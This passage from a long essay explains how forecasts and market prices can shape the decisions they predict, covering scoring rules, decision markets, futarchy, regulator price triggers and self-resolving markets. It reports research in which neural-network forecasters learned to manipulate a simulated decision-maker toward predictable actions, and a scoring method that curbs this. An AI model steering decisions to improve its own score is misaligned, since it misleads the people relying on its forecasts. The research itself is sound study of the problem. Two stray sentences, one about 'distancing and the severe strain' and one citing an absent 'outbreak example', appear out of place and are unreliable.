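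The forecast for B in that example is accurate, but a forecaster may also misreport the chance for the action that the decision-maker takes. Suppose a hospital will adopt a new treatment only if its forecast success rate is above 85%. The true rate is 80%, compared with 50% for the old treatment. If the forecaster reports honestly, the hospital keeps the old treatment and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. Reporting 86% for the new treatment gets it adopted and lowers that loss to about 0.16. Boeken and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no ordinary scoring rule can prevent such misreports for every way a decision-maker might respond.

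Hudson gives a case with worse consequences. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single number, no forecast is accurate, and the one with the lowest expected loss is exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care. If the unit asks for both conditional forecasts, accurate forecasts are possible, but a forecaster who cares only about the score will report 90% without extra care and something higher with it. Extra care then looks harmful, so the unit withholds it. The forecaster's expected loss is 0.09, compared with 0.16 for honest forecasts.

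Traders have a further motive in a *decision market*, which is a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each action, whose prices decide which action to take. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed the idea in 1999, suggested cancelling all trades on the actions not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can go wrong when a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third.

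This market rewards traders for improving on the previous forecast. If the trader, who knows that solar is a poor investment, corrects only the solar forecast, the company picks wind, the solar trades are void, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company picks solar, and the trader earns an expected 2/9 of a point for the correction.

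### Randomising the choice

Chen and colleagues' solution has two parts. The decision-maker must leave some chance of taking every action, and must divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the company picks the project with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest forecaster's expected loss is

0.9 × (0.25 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.1875 / 0.1) = 0.4375.

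The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the losses for A and B. If the forecaster reports 20% for A, the company picks A only 10% of the time, but the loss for A is then multiplied by ten, and the expected loss rises to 0.5275. The forecaster no longer gains by changing which project the company favours, so they do best by reporting honestly on both projects.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question the assistant is unlikely to mark, unless it counts for proportionally more when it is marked. They also prove that every action must have some chance of being chosen. If the company will never pick B after some set of forecasts, two traders who disagree only about B expect the same payment for any given report, so the payments cannot make honesty the single best strategy for both.

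The drawback is that the company sometimes knowingly takes the worse action, which in the example lowers its chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. An intensive care unit that withheld extra care from a tenth of its patients would see seven more deaths per hundred patients than one that gave it to all of them. The decision-maker can make bad actions as rare as they like, but the score for an action with a probability of one in a thousand must be multiplied by a thousand, so payments become very uneven. Hudson also points out that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. If forecasters doubt that the company would take such an action, they have no reason to be honest about it.

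Forecasters do not need to know in advance how likely the company is to choose each action. The company can set these probabilities after seeing the final forecasts, as long as forecasters trust it to give every action some chance. In a market, however, the guarantee covers only traders who consider one forecast at a time. A trader who plans several trades may still gain by misleading others first and correcting the price later.

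*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts the method to ordinary trading. When the company has a 10% chance of picking B, a contract on B's success pays $10 if the company picks B and B succeeds. Since B's chance of success is 25%, the contract is worth 25 cents on average, the same as a $1 contract in an ordinary market. But the buyer of the $10 contract loses the whole stake 97.5% of the time, and gets no refund if the company picks A.

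*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding randomisation by asking forecasters to predict an observable proxy for each action's consequences. For instance, a company could run small pilots of both projects, pay forecasters for predicting the pilots' results, and always pick the project with the better forecast. This works only as well as the pilots' results predict those of the full projects.

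### Paying for good results

A decision-maker can instead pay the forecaster more when things go well. If the company pays $1 for a success, the forecaster earns an average of 50 cents by recommending A and 25 cents by recommending B, so both the forecaster and the company prefer A. This doesn't contradict Othman and Sandholm's proof, because the payment favours some outcomes over others.

A fixed bonus gives the forecaster a reason to recommend the best action, but not to state its chance of success accurately. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by having the company sell the forecaster shares in the project at a range of prices. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the company offers 100 shares, the first at 1 cent, the second at 2 cents, and so on. A forecaster who thinks A has a 50% chance of success buys the shares that cost up to 50 cents,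 which reveals that estimate. The forecaster expects a profit of $12.25 if the company chooses A and $3 if it chooses B, and so still recommends A.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment scheme that always rewards the best recommendation can reveal only the recommended action's expected utility for the decision-maker. If the scheme also rewarded other details, a forecaster would sometimes recommend an action because those details were easy to predict. For a project that can only succeed or fail, the expected utility is enough, because it gives the chance of success. But a government choosing an epidemic policy might want separate forecasts of deaths, school closures and hospital admissions, and the scheme gives forecasters no strict incentive to get each of these right.

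Boeken and colleagues show how to get more detail if the decision-maker knows that the best action is better than the others by at least a certain amount. The decision-maker adds an ordinary accuracy score for the recommended action, scaled to be too small to outweigh that gap. If the company knows that one project's chance of success is at least 20 points higher than the other's, it can add an accuracy bonus of up to 20 cents to the $1 payment for success. This method is least useful when the options are close, which is often when a decision-maker most wants advice.

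Another option is to divide the work between two people. One recommends an action and receives a share of the results. The other forecasts the action's outcome after the decision is made and is scored on accuracy in the ordinary way. The forecaster can't affect the choice, but the forecast arrives too late to inform it.

All these schemes require the decision-maker to say in advance what counts as a good result and to measure it afterwards. Hudson considers this the main drawback, because people find it hard to specify everything they value, and an action might change what they value or how honestly they can report it. The schemes also don't reward accurate forecasts about rejected actions.

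Paying experts by results is also hard to combine with an ordinary prediction market. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if several experts advise on a decision, the scheme should not let any of them bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a bad action. But ordinary prediction markets rely on such bets to bring down prices that are too high.

### Making forecasters compete

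Hudson's solution avoids both randomising and specifying a measure of success. The decision-maker consults at least two forecasters and pays each one their own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. With two forecasters and the Brier score, if the true chance of success for the chosen action is q and the forecasters report p₁ and p₂, the first forecaster's expected payment is

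(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The variance cancels out because both forecasters are predicting the same event. Neither therefore gains by making the event more predictable, and each wants to be as accurate as possible about whichever action the decision-maker takes.

The decision-maker also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, the decision-maker takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action and picks the action that looks best. A set of reports is an equilibrium if neither forecaster could gain by changing only their own. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, the decision-maker picks the best action and both forecasts for it are accurate.

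In equilibrium, every forecaster must expect a payment of zero. The proof shows that any false report that leads to the wrong decision would let another forecaster earn more than zero. Suppose both forecasters report 20% for project A, so the company picks B. Either could instead report the true 50%, get the company to pick A, and gain 0.3² = 0.09. Suppose instead that one forecaster reports 80% for B and the other reports the true 25%. The company still picks B, because it uses the more favourable forecast, and the honest forecaster gains 0.55², or about 0.30.

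Forecasts about the rejected action can still be false in equilibrium, but only within limits. If B's true chance were 45% and one forecaster reported 10%, the other could report 51%, get B chosen over A, and gain about 0.12. Hudson also shows that a decision-maker who wants honest forecasts for several actions can randomise among only those actions. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this leaves no chance of taking a disastrous action.

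Competition also makes it practical to choose from a long list of actions. A decision-maker can divide the list in half, ask for forecasts about each half, keep the better half and repeat. This finds the best of 1,024 actions in ten comparisons. Hudson proves that forecasters remain honest even though their early answers affect later questions.

According to Hudson's uniqueness theorem, any scoring rule that treats outcomes alike and gives these incentives must have this zero-sum form. Honest conditional forecasts are therefore unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem does not cover rules that favour some outcomes, such as paying a forecaster based on the company's results.

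Hudson also tested the method by training small neural networks to forecast in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker chose actions based on the forecasts, and training accounted for how each forecast changed the choice. Networks trained on an ordinary accuracy score became the most accurate about the actions taken, because they steered the decision-maker towards actions with predictable outcomes. Their accuracy across all actions improved at first but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

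In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker. Training a network to compete against an exact copy of itself reduced manipulation about as well as training it where its forecasts could not affect the decision. Manipulation fell further and faster when Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network so that the two competing forecasts differed slightly. In the first version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) suggested that these differences led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions. The later version suggests instead that they gave the more accurate forecaster a reason to get an action chosen.

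The experiments do not directly test the theorem, which assumes a decision-maker who always chooses the action with the best forecast. The simulated decision-maker favoured actions with better forecasts but did not always choose the best one. The results held under several variations, including a different scoring rule and more than two forecasters.

The theorem's most important assumption is that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Without it, a forecaster can again have the same motive as Chen and colleagues' solar trader. Suppose the first forecaster knows that A has a 50% chance and B has a 25% chance, while the second sincerely believes 40% for A and 45% for B. If the first is honest, the company picks A, and the first forecaster gains 0.1² = 0.01. If the first reports 30% for A, the more favourable forecast for A is now 40%, below the 45% for B, so the company picks B and the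 first forecaster gains 0.2² = 0.04. The first forecaster therefore wants the company to pick the project about which the rival is more wrong, regardless of which project is more predictable.

Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as a priority for further work, and notes that slight differences between forecasts did not lead to dishonesty in the experiments. The assumption is more plausible for two copies of one AI model than for two human experts, who are usually worth consulting together because they know different things.

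### When the decision reveals hidden information

A decision market can lead to the wrong action even if every trader is honest. A conditional price shows what traders expect to happen if someone takes an action, taking into account anything they would learn from the fact that someone took it. But to choose well, a decision-maker needs to know what the action would cause.

Hanson calls the difference *Decision Selection Bias* and illustrates it with a company that may dismiss its chief executive. Suppose there is an even chance that the company has a serious hidden problem, and only the board knows whether it does. Without a problem, the share price will be $100 whether the chief executive stays or goes. With a problem, it will be $60 if the chief executive stays and $70 if they go. If traders expect the board to dismiss the chief executive only if there is a problem, the price conditional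 on dismissal is $70 and the price conditional on keeping them is $100. Keeping the chief executive looks $30 better, although dismissal would never lower the share price and would raise it by $5 on average. A hidden factor distorted the forecast about distancing and the severe strain in the same way.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an early numerical example about a nuclear attack on the United States. Whether Kim Jong-Un is still in power affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of being elected and the chance of an attack. A market would therefore put the chance of an attack if Clinton wins at one third, even though the link between her winning and an attack is not causal. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the blogger dynomight pointed out that traders would expect the blog's readers to be more charming than other people, although reading it does not make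 people more charming.

These arguments matter most for Hanson's larger proposal, futarchy. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes it as a form of government in which people choose goals democratically and betting markets decide which policies would achieve them. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), dynomight compares such markets to studies of vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. A market on whether a random person will die should therefore give lower odds of death if that person has high vitamin D, even if the vitamin does nothing. Medical researchers deal with this problem by running randomised trials.

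Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he had been discussing the flaw since 1999 and had published remedies. One is to let people with inside information trade. If board members who know about the problem trade enough, the prices move to $60 and $70 before the decision, and the market correctly favours dismissal. Another is to announce the time of the decision just beforehand, so that traders need not worry that the board will learn something after they trade.

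Hanson's supporters also suggest letting the market make the decision. If the company dismisses its chief executive whenever the dismissal price is higher, the dismissal reveals nothing beyond what the prices already showed. This seems right for the final prices, but earlier prices can still mislead. A morning trader knows that a proposal will pass that evening only if other traders come to favour it, perhaps because of good news during the day, so the morning price for the case where it passes already allows for such news. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues more broadly that the success of ordinary prediction markets gives little reason to trust markets that control what they predict.

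Letting the market decide also brings back the incentive problem. If a company always follows the higher price, a trader can gain by lying, as the last trader did about wind in the energy company's choice between solar and wind. Removing the board's discretion solves the problem of hidden information but not that of dishonest trading.

Hanson also notes that randomising can solve both problems. A decision made by coin toss gives traders no information about the company, so prices conditional on the coin toss measure the decision's effects. Hanson has suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. But if traders' contracts cover every rejection, they also cover proposals that failed because of bad news, and the price reflects both kinds of rejection. Contracts that cover only random rejections avoid this, but traders will have less reason to study them. If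 a contract has a 5% chance of counting and its price is wrong by 10 cents, correcting it earns a trader half a cent on average.

Whether the flaw is fundamental or minor therefore depends on how people use the market. A company can keep the bias small if it decides immediately after trading closes, lets informed people trade and sometimes decides at random. Voters who consult a market about which presidential candidate would be better for the economy can do none of these things, so they should not read the difference between the two prices as the effect of electing one candidate instead of the other.

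### Markets that govern with real money

Some organisations whose members hold a tradable crypto token use decision markets to govern themselves. Traders buy and sell the token in two conditional markets, one for the case where a proposal passes and one for the case where it fails. If the token is worth more in the first market, the organisation adopts the proposal. Decision markets suit these organisations in some respects, because the token's price is a measure of success that all holders share, and the market prices determine the decision.

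*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on a research forum for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, describes ways a proposer can make traders price the token higher if the proposal passes than if it fails, without creating matching value for token holders. For example, a large holder might ask for a grant and threaten to sell all their tokens if the organisation refuses. Traders who believe the threat will pay less for the token if the proposal fails, so the grant may pass even if the work it funds is worthless. The prices may be accurate forecasts, but the holder has created the difference between them to get the grant.

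The post concludes that a secure version cannot yet run without human control. Someone has to review proposals before trading begins, and some of the suggested penalties also require human judgement. The reviewers therefore hold some of the power that the market was meant to replace. This matters less for a company with a trusted board than for an organisation that wants anyone to be able to make a proposal.

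Organisations cannot easily tell from these markets' records whether following them leads to good decisions. If an organisation adopts a proposal and its token rises by 10%, nobody can observe what the token would have done had the proposal failed. A run of good results could mean that the adopted proposals were good, or only that token prices were rising generally. Comparing adopted proposals with rejected ones does not help much, because traders already expected the adopted ones to do better. If organisations rejected some of the favoured proposals at random, as Hanson suggests, they could compare those with the favoured proposals they adopted. Over enough proposals, the difference in later token prices would show how much they had gained by following the market.

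## Market prices that trigger the action they predict

A decision market has a separate price for each action, but most officials and company boards who consult markets look at an ordinary price, such as a bank's share price, which already includes traders' guesses about what the officials or board will do. *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices* (Bernanke, 2004) gives the usual reason for consulting such prices, which is that the returns on most financial assets depend on future economic conditions, so their prices can give policymakers timely information. Using prices this way becomes difficult when traders know that someone will act on them.

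### A regulator with a trigger at 50

Suppose a bank's shares are worth V if nobody intervenes. Traders know V but the regulator does not, and the regulator must intervene whenever the share price is below 50. A price is consistent if it equals the value of the shares after the regulator responds to it. Such a price is a fixed point, measured in money instead of probability.

If the action adds 20 to the value of the shares, a bank with V = 40 has no consistent price. A price of 40 triggers the action, which makes the shares worth 60, but a price of 60 does not trigger it, so the shares are worth 40. If the action instead removes 20, a bank with V = 60 has two consistent prices. At 60 the regulator does nothing and the shares are worth 60, while at 40 the regulator acts and they are worth 40.

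| Value without action | Consistent price if action adds 20 | Consistent price if action removes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | V + 20 | V − 20 |
| 30 up to 50 | None | V − 20 |
| 50 up to 70 | V | V or V − 20 |
| 70 or more | V | V |

If a helpful action stops when the price reaches 50, the value of the shares jumps down at that price, which can leave no fixed point, as in the outbreak example. If a harmful action stops there instead, the value jumps up, which can create two fixed points.

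### Why a good policy makes the price less informative

A regulator who is free to use judgement would rather act whenever V, the bank's value without intervention, is below 50, whatever the price. Suppose the regulator could do this, and that acting adds 20 to the bank's value. A bank with V = 40 would then trade at 60 because traders expect a rescue, the same price as a bank with V = 60 that they don't expect to be rescued. The regulator couldn't tell from the price which bank was weaker. If it never intervened, the price would equal V.

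Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, point out that company managers face the same problem. Some managers announce an acquisition and cancel it if the share price falls. If traders expect managers to cancel bad deals, the price will hardly fall when one is announced. Bond and colleagues also cite evidence that the price of weaker banks' debt rises after an unexpectedly poor examination rating, as it would if investors expected the regulator to step in.

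Prices can also lose information because traders stop looking for it. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that a government that learns from prices may weaken speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. For example, a speculator who discovers that a bank is in trouble would normally profit by selling its shares short. If the sale lowers the price enough to trigger a rescue, the shares recover and the speculator loses money.

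### Steering by inflation forecasts

Economists encountered this problem in monetary policy before they studied it in bank regulation. Central banks want to predict inflation, and private forecasters or traders in inflation-linked assets may know things that central banks don't.

Suppose a central bank has an inflation target of 2%, and a surge in demand that only private forecasters can see will push inflation to 4% unless the bank offsets it. If the forecasters expect the bank to hit its target, they forecast 2%. The bank then has no reason to raise interest rates, so inflation will be 4%. If they forecast 4%, the bank offsets the whole surge and inflation is 2%.

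A bank that responds less than fully avoids this problem. Suppose it lowers inflation by k points for every point the forecast is above 2%. The accurate forecast x then satisfies x = 4 − k(x − 2), so it is above target by 2/(1 + k) points. With k = 1 the forecast is 3%, and with k = 9 it is 2.2%. A stronger response brings inflation closer to the target, but it also makes the surge less visible in the forecast. With k = 9, an error of 0.1 points in the published forecast would change inflation by 0.9 points.

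In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) analysed a fuller model, in which prices adjust slowly and shocks affect both demand and supply. They looked for rational expectations equilibria, outcomes in which everyone's expectations are right given how everyone else responds. Strict targeting of private forecasts typically ruled out any such equilibrium, and policies close to strict targeting were likely to have undesirable properties. More general forecast-based rules were especially likely to allow many equilibria. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

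The economist Scott Sumner, who wants markets to run monetary policy, disagrees with that conclusion. In Cato Unbound (2009), he notes that Bernanke and Woodford also suggested an alternative, using the market to identify the policy setting that would hit the target. His *A Market-Driven Nominal GDP Targeting Regime* (2013) proposes doing this with futures contracts on nominal GDP, the economy's total output in current prices. If the target is 3.65% growth, the central bank offers to buy or sell unlimited contracts at $1.0365. Traders who expect 5% growth will buy, because each contract should pay about $1.05. The central bank responds to net buying by shrinking the money supply until traders expect growth to be on target.

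The contract's price is fixed under this plan, so the central bank learns from the orders. The economist James Hamilton doubted that quantities would be as informative as prices. Sumner's other version is an auction in which traders state how many contracts they would buy or sell at each of several policy settings, and the central bank picks the setting at which purchases and sales balance. Both versions avoid the circularity objection, because the central bank doesn't have to infer a shock from a price that its own policy holds steady. They may still attract too few informed traders, because if the policy works, the contracts are worth about what they cost and traders earn little from research. No market in nominal GDP futures existed in 2013, so Sumner could not test the plan on real trading.

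### What the regulator must already know

Bond and colleagues ask when a regulator can combine the market price with private information and still act correctly. In their model, traders collectively know what the bank would be worth without intervention. The regulator has only an estimate of that value, with an error equally likely to fall anywhere between −κ and κ. Intervention is costly to the regulator, so it is worthwhile only for banks whose value is below a cut-off. The regulator cannot commit to a rule in advance, and traders cannot see the regulator's estimate.

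If intervention lowers the share price, the regulator can infer a bank's value, V, from its price without private information. With a cut-off of 50 and an action that removes 20, banks below 50 trade under 30 and the rest trade at 50 or more, so each price corresponds to one value. This inference also rules out the second consistent price that a mechanical trigger allows. If traders priced a bank with V = 60 at 40 because they expected intervention, the regulator would realise that a bank with V = 40 would trade at 20, infer that V was 60, and do nothing.

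If intervention adds 20, a price of 60 means that V is either 40 with intervention or 60 without it. A regulator whose estimate of V is never off by more than 10 can tell which and act correctly. If the estimate can be off by more, it sometimes fits both values, and no equilibrium exists. The proof that none exists is short for a regulator with no private information. If two values of V had the same price, the regulator would treat them alike, so their prices would differ, which is a contradiction. If every value had its own price, the regulator could infer V from the price and would act only when V is below 50, but then V = 40 and V = 60 would both have a price of 60. Bond and colleagues interpret the lack of an equilibrium as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers refuse to quote prices because they would lose money.

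A moderately good estimate can make the right outcome possible without guaranteeing it. If traders think the regulator will sometimes rescue banks just above the cut-off, those banks' share prices rise to match the prices of banks just below it. The regulator then finds it harder to tell the two groups apart and sometimes rescues banks above the cut-off, as traders expected. With shares, whose value curves upwards as the bank's prospects improve, this leads to too much intervention. A regulator who watches a security whose value curves the other way, as debt often does, may intervene too little.

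Bond and colleagues treat market prices and bank examinations as complements. A regulator who cut back on examinations because the market provides free information would be less able to use that information. Bond and colleagues assume that traders know more than the regulator, but the results also hold if the regulator occasionally knows more.

They consider several repairs:

- *Watching shares and debt together.* This rules out the mistaken outcomes when the regulator's estimate is moderately good, but does not help when it is poor.
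- *Publishing the regulator's estimate before trading.* This has the same benefit and the same limit. It could also backfire, because banks may be less open with examiners who will publish what they find. In later work on how speculators respond, Bond and Goldstein, in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, find that governments do best to limit some kinds of transparency.
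- *Trading a security that pays $1 if the regulator intervenes.* If the shares trade at 60 and this security trades near $1, traders expect a rescue and V must be 40. If it trades near zero, V must be 60. In theory this works however little the regulator knows, provided that everyone can verify whether an intervention took place.

Committing to a rule in advance helps less. Suppose the regulator promises always to act if the price is 45 or lower, never to act if it is 55 or higher, and to act with a steadily falling probability in between. A bank with V = 40 then trades at 50, because the regulator has an even chance of adding 20. Every value of V now has its own price, but the regulator leaves half of the banks with V = 40 without help, despite knowing from the price that they need it. If traders suspected that the regulator would break its promise and help all of these banks, the price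 would rise and the problem would return. Bond and colleagues prove that any rule based only on the share price departs from the regulator's preferred policy over a range of values at least as wide as the action's effect, which is 20 here.

### Bank debt that converts at a market price

After the 2008 financial crisis, several economists proposed that a low share price should automatically trigger the conversion of contingent capital, which is debt that turns into shares when a bank gets into trouble. The bank then gains capital when it is hardest to raise. Conversion raises the share price if debtholders receive few new shares in exchange for the cancelled debt, and lowers it if they receive many.

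In *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, Sundaresan and Wang (2015) studied bonds that convert automatically, so investors cannot choose when to convert. They concluded that share and bond prices have a unique equilibrium only if nobody expects the conversion to transfer value between shareholders and bondholders. This condition would rule out conversions that penalise bank managers for taking excessive risks.

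Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error that invalidates the theorem behind this conclusion. Using a model consistent with Sundaresan and Wang's framework, they showed that a unique equilibrium can exist when conversion benefits bondholders and penalises shareholders. Sundaresan and Wang had claimed that this case has several equilibria.

The earlier example suggests why continuous trading can remove the second equilibrium. Suppose conversion lowers the value of the shares by 20, the trigger is a share price of 50, and traders expect conversion only when V falls to 50. When V is 51, conversion is probably close, so the shares are worth little more than 30 and the bonds should already have converted. The same argument rules out every conversion point below V = 70, where the shares are worth exactly the trigger price of 50 after conversion. This leaves one equilibrium, but the bonds convert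 well before V reaches 50. A designer who wanted conversion at V = 50 would have to set the trigger at a share price of 30. The argument does not work when conversion raises the share price, because a bank near the trigger then becomes more valuable and moves away from it.

### Price triggers in the laboratory

Nobody could test these theories on real bonds, because all the contingent capital issued by 2018 used accounting figures as triggers. Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013) instead ran 34 laboratory sessions with 424 students for *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*. In each trading period, ten traders bought and sold an asset worth between $2 and $8 in laboratory money. Six traders knew its full value, and the other four received 60 cents less for it, which gave them a reason to sell. Traders did not know which group they were in.

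Conversion raised the asset's value by $2 in some sessions and lowered it by $2 in others. It was correct only if the asset was worth less than $5. Under the fixed trigger, conversion happened automatically if the median price was below $5. In other sessions, students acting as regulators saw the median price and decided whether to convert, earning $10 for a correct decision. They had no private information about the asset's value.

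| Who decides | Effect of conversion | Values for which theory predicts trouble | Highest rate of wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Adds $2 | $3 to $5 | 58%, for values of $4.40 to $4.99 |
| Fixed trigger | Removes $2 | $5 to $7 | 67%, for values of $5.00 to $5.59 |
| Regulator | Adds $2 | $3 to $7 | 50%, for values of $5.00 to $5.59 |
| Regulator | Removes $2 | None | 45%, for values of $5.00 to $5.59 |

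When conversion was impossible, prices differed from the asset's value by an average of only 14 to 28 cents. When conversion added $2 to the value, this average error rose by $1.41 under the fixed trigger and by $1.30 with a regulator for assets worth $4.40 to $4.99. When conversion under the fixed trigger subtracted $2, the error rose by 43 cents for assets worth $5.00 to $5.59.

The largest pricing errors result partly from how Davis and colleagues measured them. For an asset worth $4.80 before conversion, they compared the market price with $6.80, its value after a correct conversion. Under the fixed trigger, a price of $6.80 would have prevented the conversion, so traders could not have reached that benchmark and kept the $2 that the conversion added.

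The wrong decisions fit the theory only roughly. The theory predicts mistakes up to $2 from the cut-off, but most occurred within 60 cents of it, and regulators made many even where the theory predicts none. Noise probably explains some of these mistakes. Prices were about 20 cents too low even without conversion, so an asset worth $5.10 could easily have traded below $5 and triggered a conversion. Some traders also could not tell whether an asset that close to $5 was above or below the cut-off.

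Davis and colleagues also tested the security that pays $1 if the regulator intervenes. When conversion added $2, the security lowered the average pricing error by about 70 cents for assets worth $3.00 to $4.99, and regulators made fewer mistakes over most of the range. It did not reduce mistakes for assets worth $5.00 to $5.59, where its average price of 52 cents gave regulators almost no guidance. When conversion removed $2, the security did not significantly reduce mistakes anywhere. The theoretical fix assumes that traders can predict the regulator's decision, but they could not do so near the cut-off.

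Giving regulators private information also helped less than Bond and colleagues' model might suggest. In a second experiment, with 234 students, each regulator had a 50% chance of learning the asset's true value. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018), traders tended to behave as if the regulators always knew it, so prices misled the regulators who did not. When conversion raised the asset's value, the resulting mistakes outweighed the gain from informed decisions, so the fixed trigger did better. The experiment differed from the model, in which the regulator always has an estimate of known precision. When the experimenters let regulators pay to wait for better information, the regulators waited too often.

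In this second experiment, Davis and Prescott (2017) found that regulators made fewer mistakes than a fixed trigger when conversion lowered the asset's value, and more when conversion raised it. This fits the theory fairly well, since a price is easier to interpret when intervention pushes it further down.

In the experiments, both fixed triggers and regulators did well when the asset's value was far from the cut-off, so the results do not show that regulators should ignore prices. Accounting triggers also have faults. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland notes that American commercial banks that failed in the financial crisis still had positive capital on their books, on average, when regulators closed them, even though their losses averaged about 25% of their assets. A share price may still give an earlier warning than such accounts, even if it is hard to interpret near the trigger.

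## Questions that resolve by the forecasts themselves

Some forecasting questions have resolution criteria that name only a forecast or a price, so nothing outside the market settles them. A bank's share price, by contrast, may depend on how traders expect a regulator to react to it, but the bank's loans and deposits also give the shares some value. Some questions that resolve by forecasts or prices alone are games or gambles, such as "Will this market close above 50%?" Others are serious attempts to get forecasts when the outcome is a century away, or when nobody will ever observe it, as with the number of lives a policy would have saved.

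### Three simple rules

Suppose people trade a contract called "The bank will fail" until noon on Friday, and the payout depends only on the last price before noon.

If the contract pays its own closing price, every price is a fixed point. Traders will pay 30 cents if they expect it to close at 30, and 90 cents if they expect it to close at 90. The bank's finances affect the price only if traders expect other traders to consider them.

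Suppose a contract pays $1 if it closes above 50 cents on Friday and nothing otherwise. Its closing price can be accurate only at zero or $1. If it were about to close at 70 cents, traders would know it was going to pay $1 and would keep buying. A price of 70 cents on Monday can still be accurate if there is a 70% chance that the contract will close above 50 cents.

If the contract instead pays $1 when it closes *below* 50 cents, no closing price is accurate. The price will hover around 50 cents, as it does for the self-referring sentence in *Logical Induction*, and the last trade will decide the result. If nobody can predict that trade, 50 cents is an accurate price until just before noon. But anyone who holds many contracts has a strong reason to make the last trade themselves.

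### Beauty contests

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs. The prize goes to whoever comes closest to the entrants' average choice, so a reader who wants to win ignores their own taste and tries to guess what the others will guess.

A market that pays its own closing price is a competition of this kind. If everyone expects the others to say 50%, each person does best by saying 50%, whatever they know about the bank. Better-informed people have the most to lose by being honest. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/1/21* (2021) gives the example of someone who overhears Vladimir Putin planning to start a nuclear war the next day. That person could make a fortune in an ordinary prediction market but should keep quiet in a beauty contest, because the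 other entrants don't know about the plan.

People do not always settle on the uninformative answer. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, compared markets that paid on a real event with otherwise identical ones that paid on features of the market itself, and found practically equivalent accuracy. A separate laboratory experiment, reported in a paper also titled *Self-resolving information markets*, found very similar trading in the two kinds of market, which fits the paper's "face value" hypothesis that people trade the same way in both. The truth is an obvious answer for strangers to agree on when they cannot talk to each other. The results are weaker evidence about markets in which someone stands to gain a lot of money from a different price.

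Another apparent success is weaker evidence. Researchers ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, and its prices correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. The replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the traders had believed they were betting on the replications, so they had the usual incentive to be accurate.

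Polymarket relies on a beauty contest even for questions about outside events. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on how Polymarket's markets resolve, and voters on the losing side forfeit their stakes to the winners. Each voter therefore wants to vote with the majority. The correct answer is the natural one to converge on, but it may be hard to identify in the ambiguous cases that need a vote.

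A small chance of a real resolution can remove the bad equilibria. Mantic's *Self-resolving*, a page about such markets on the forecasting site Manifold, recommends this together with a random closing time. Suppose the bank contract has a 5% chance of paying according to whether the bank fails and otherwise pays its closing price. If traders all put the chance of failure at 80% but expect a close at 50 cents, the contract is worth 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 80 = 51.5 cents, so they buy. The only price at which nobody wants to trade is 80 cents. However, traders earn little by correcting the price, and somebody must be able to observe whether the bank fails. The page still calls this design less robust than a simple poll.

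Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* discusses a chain of markets for forecasting distant events, such as whether America will have a higher GDP than China in 2100. A market in 2095 would pay out based on the answer, a market in 2090 would pay out based on the 2095 market's price, and so on back to the present. Each trader waits only five years, and unlike a beauty contest, the chain ends in a real event. But a reader of the blog noted that if the next market is thin, people who hold many expiring contracts can profit by moving its price, because that price settles their contracts.

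The probability forecasters give on a question about a later forecast reflects how much news they expect, as well as how likely they think the event is. Suppose a forecasting site's median for a bank failure is 50%, and an inquiry due in May will move it to either 20% or 80%. The chance that the median will be above 60% on 1 June is then 50%. If no news were due, that chance would be close to zero, even though the bank would be just as likely to fail.

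### Predicting a group of good forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, try to make the beauty contest useful by choosing the contestants. They recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into two groups that do not communicate, and pay each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the other group to be accurate should do best by working out the right answer.

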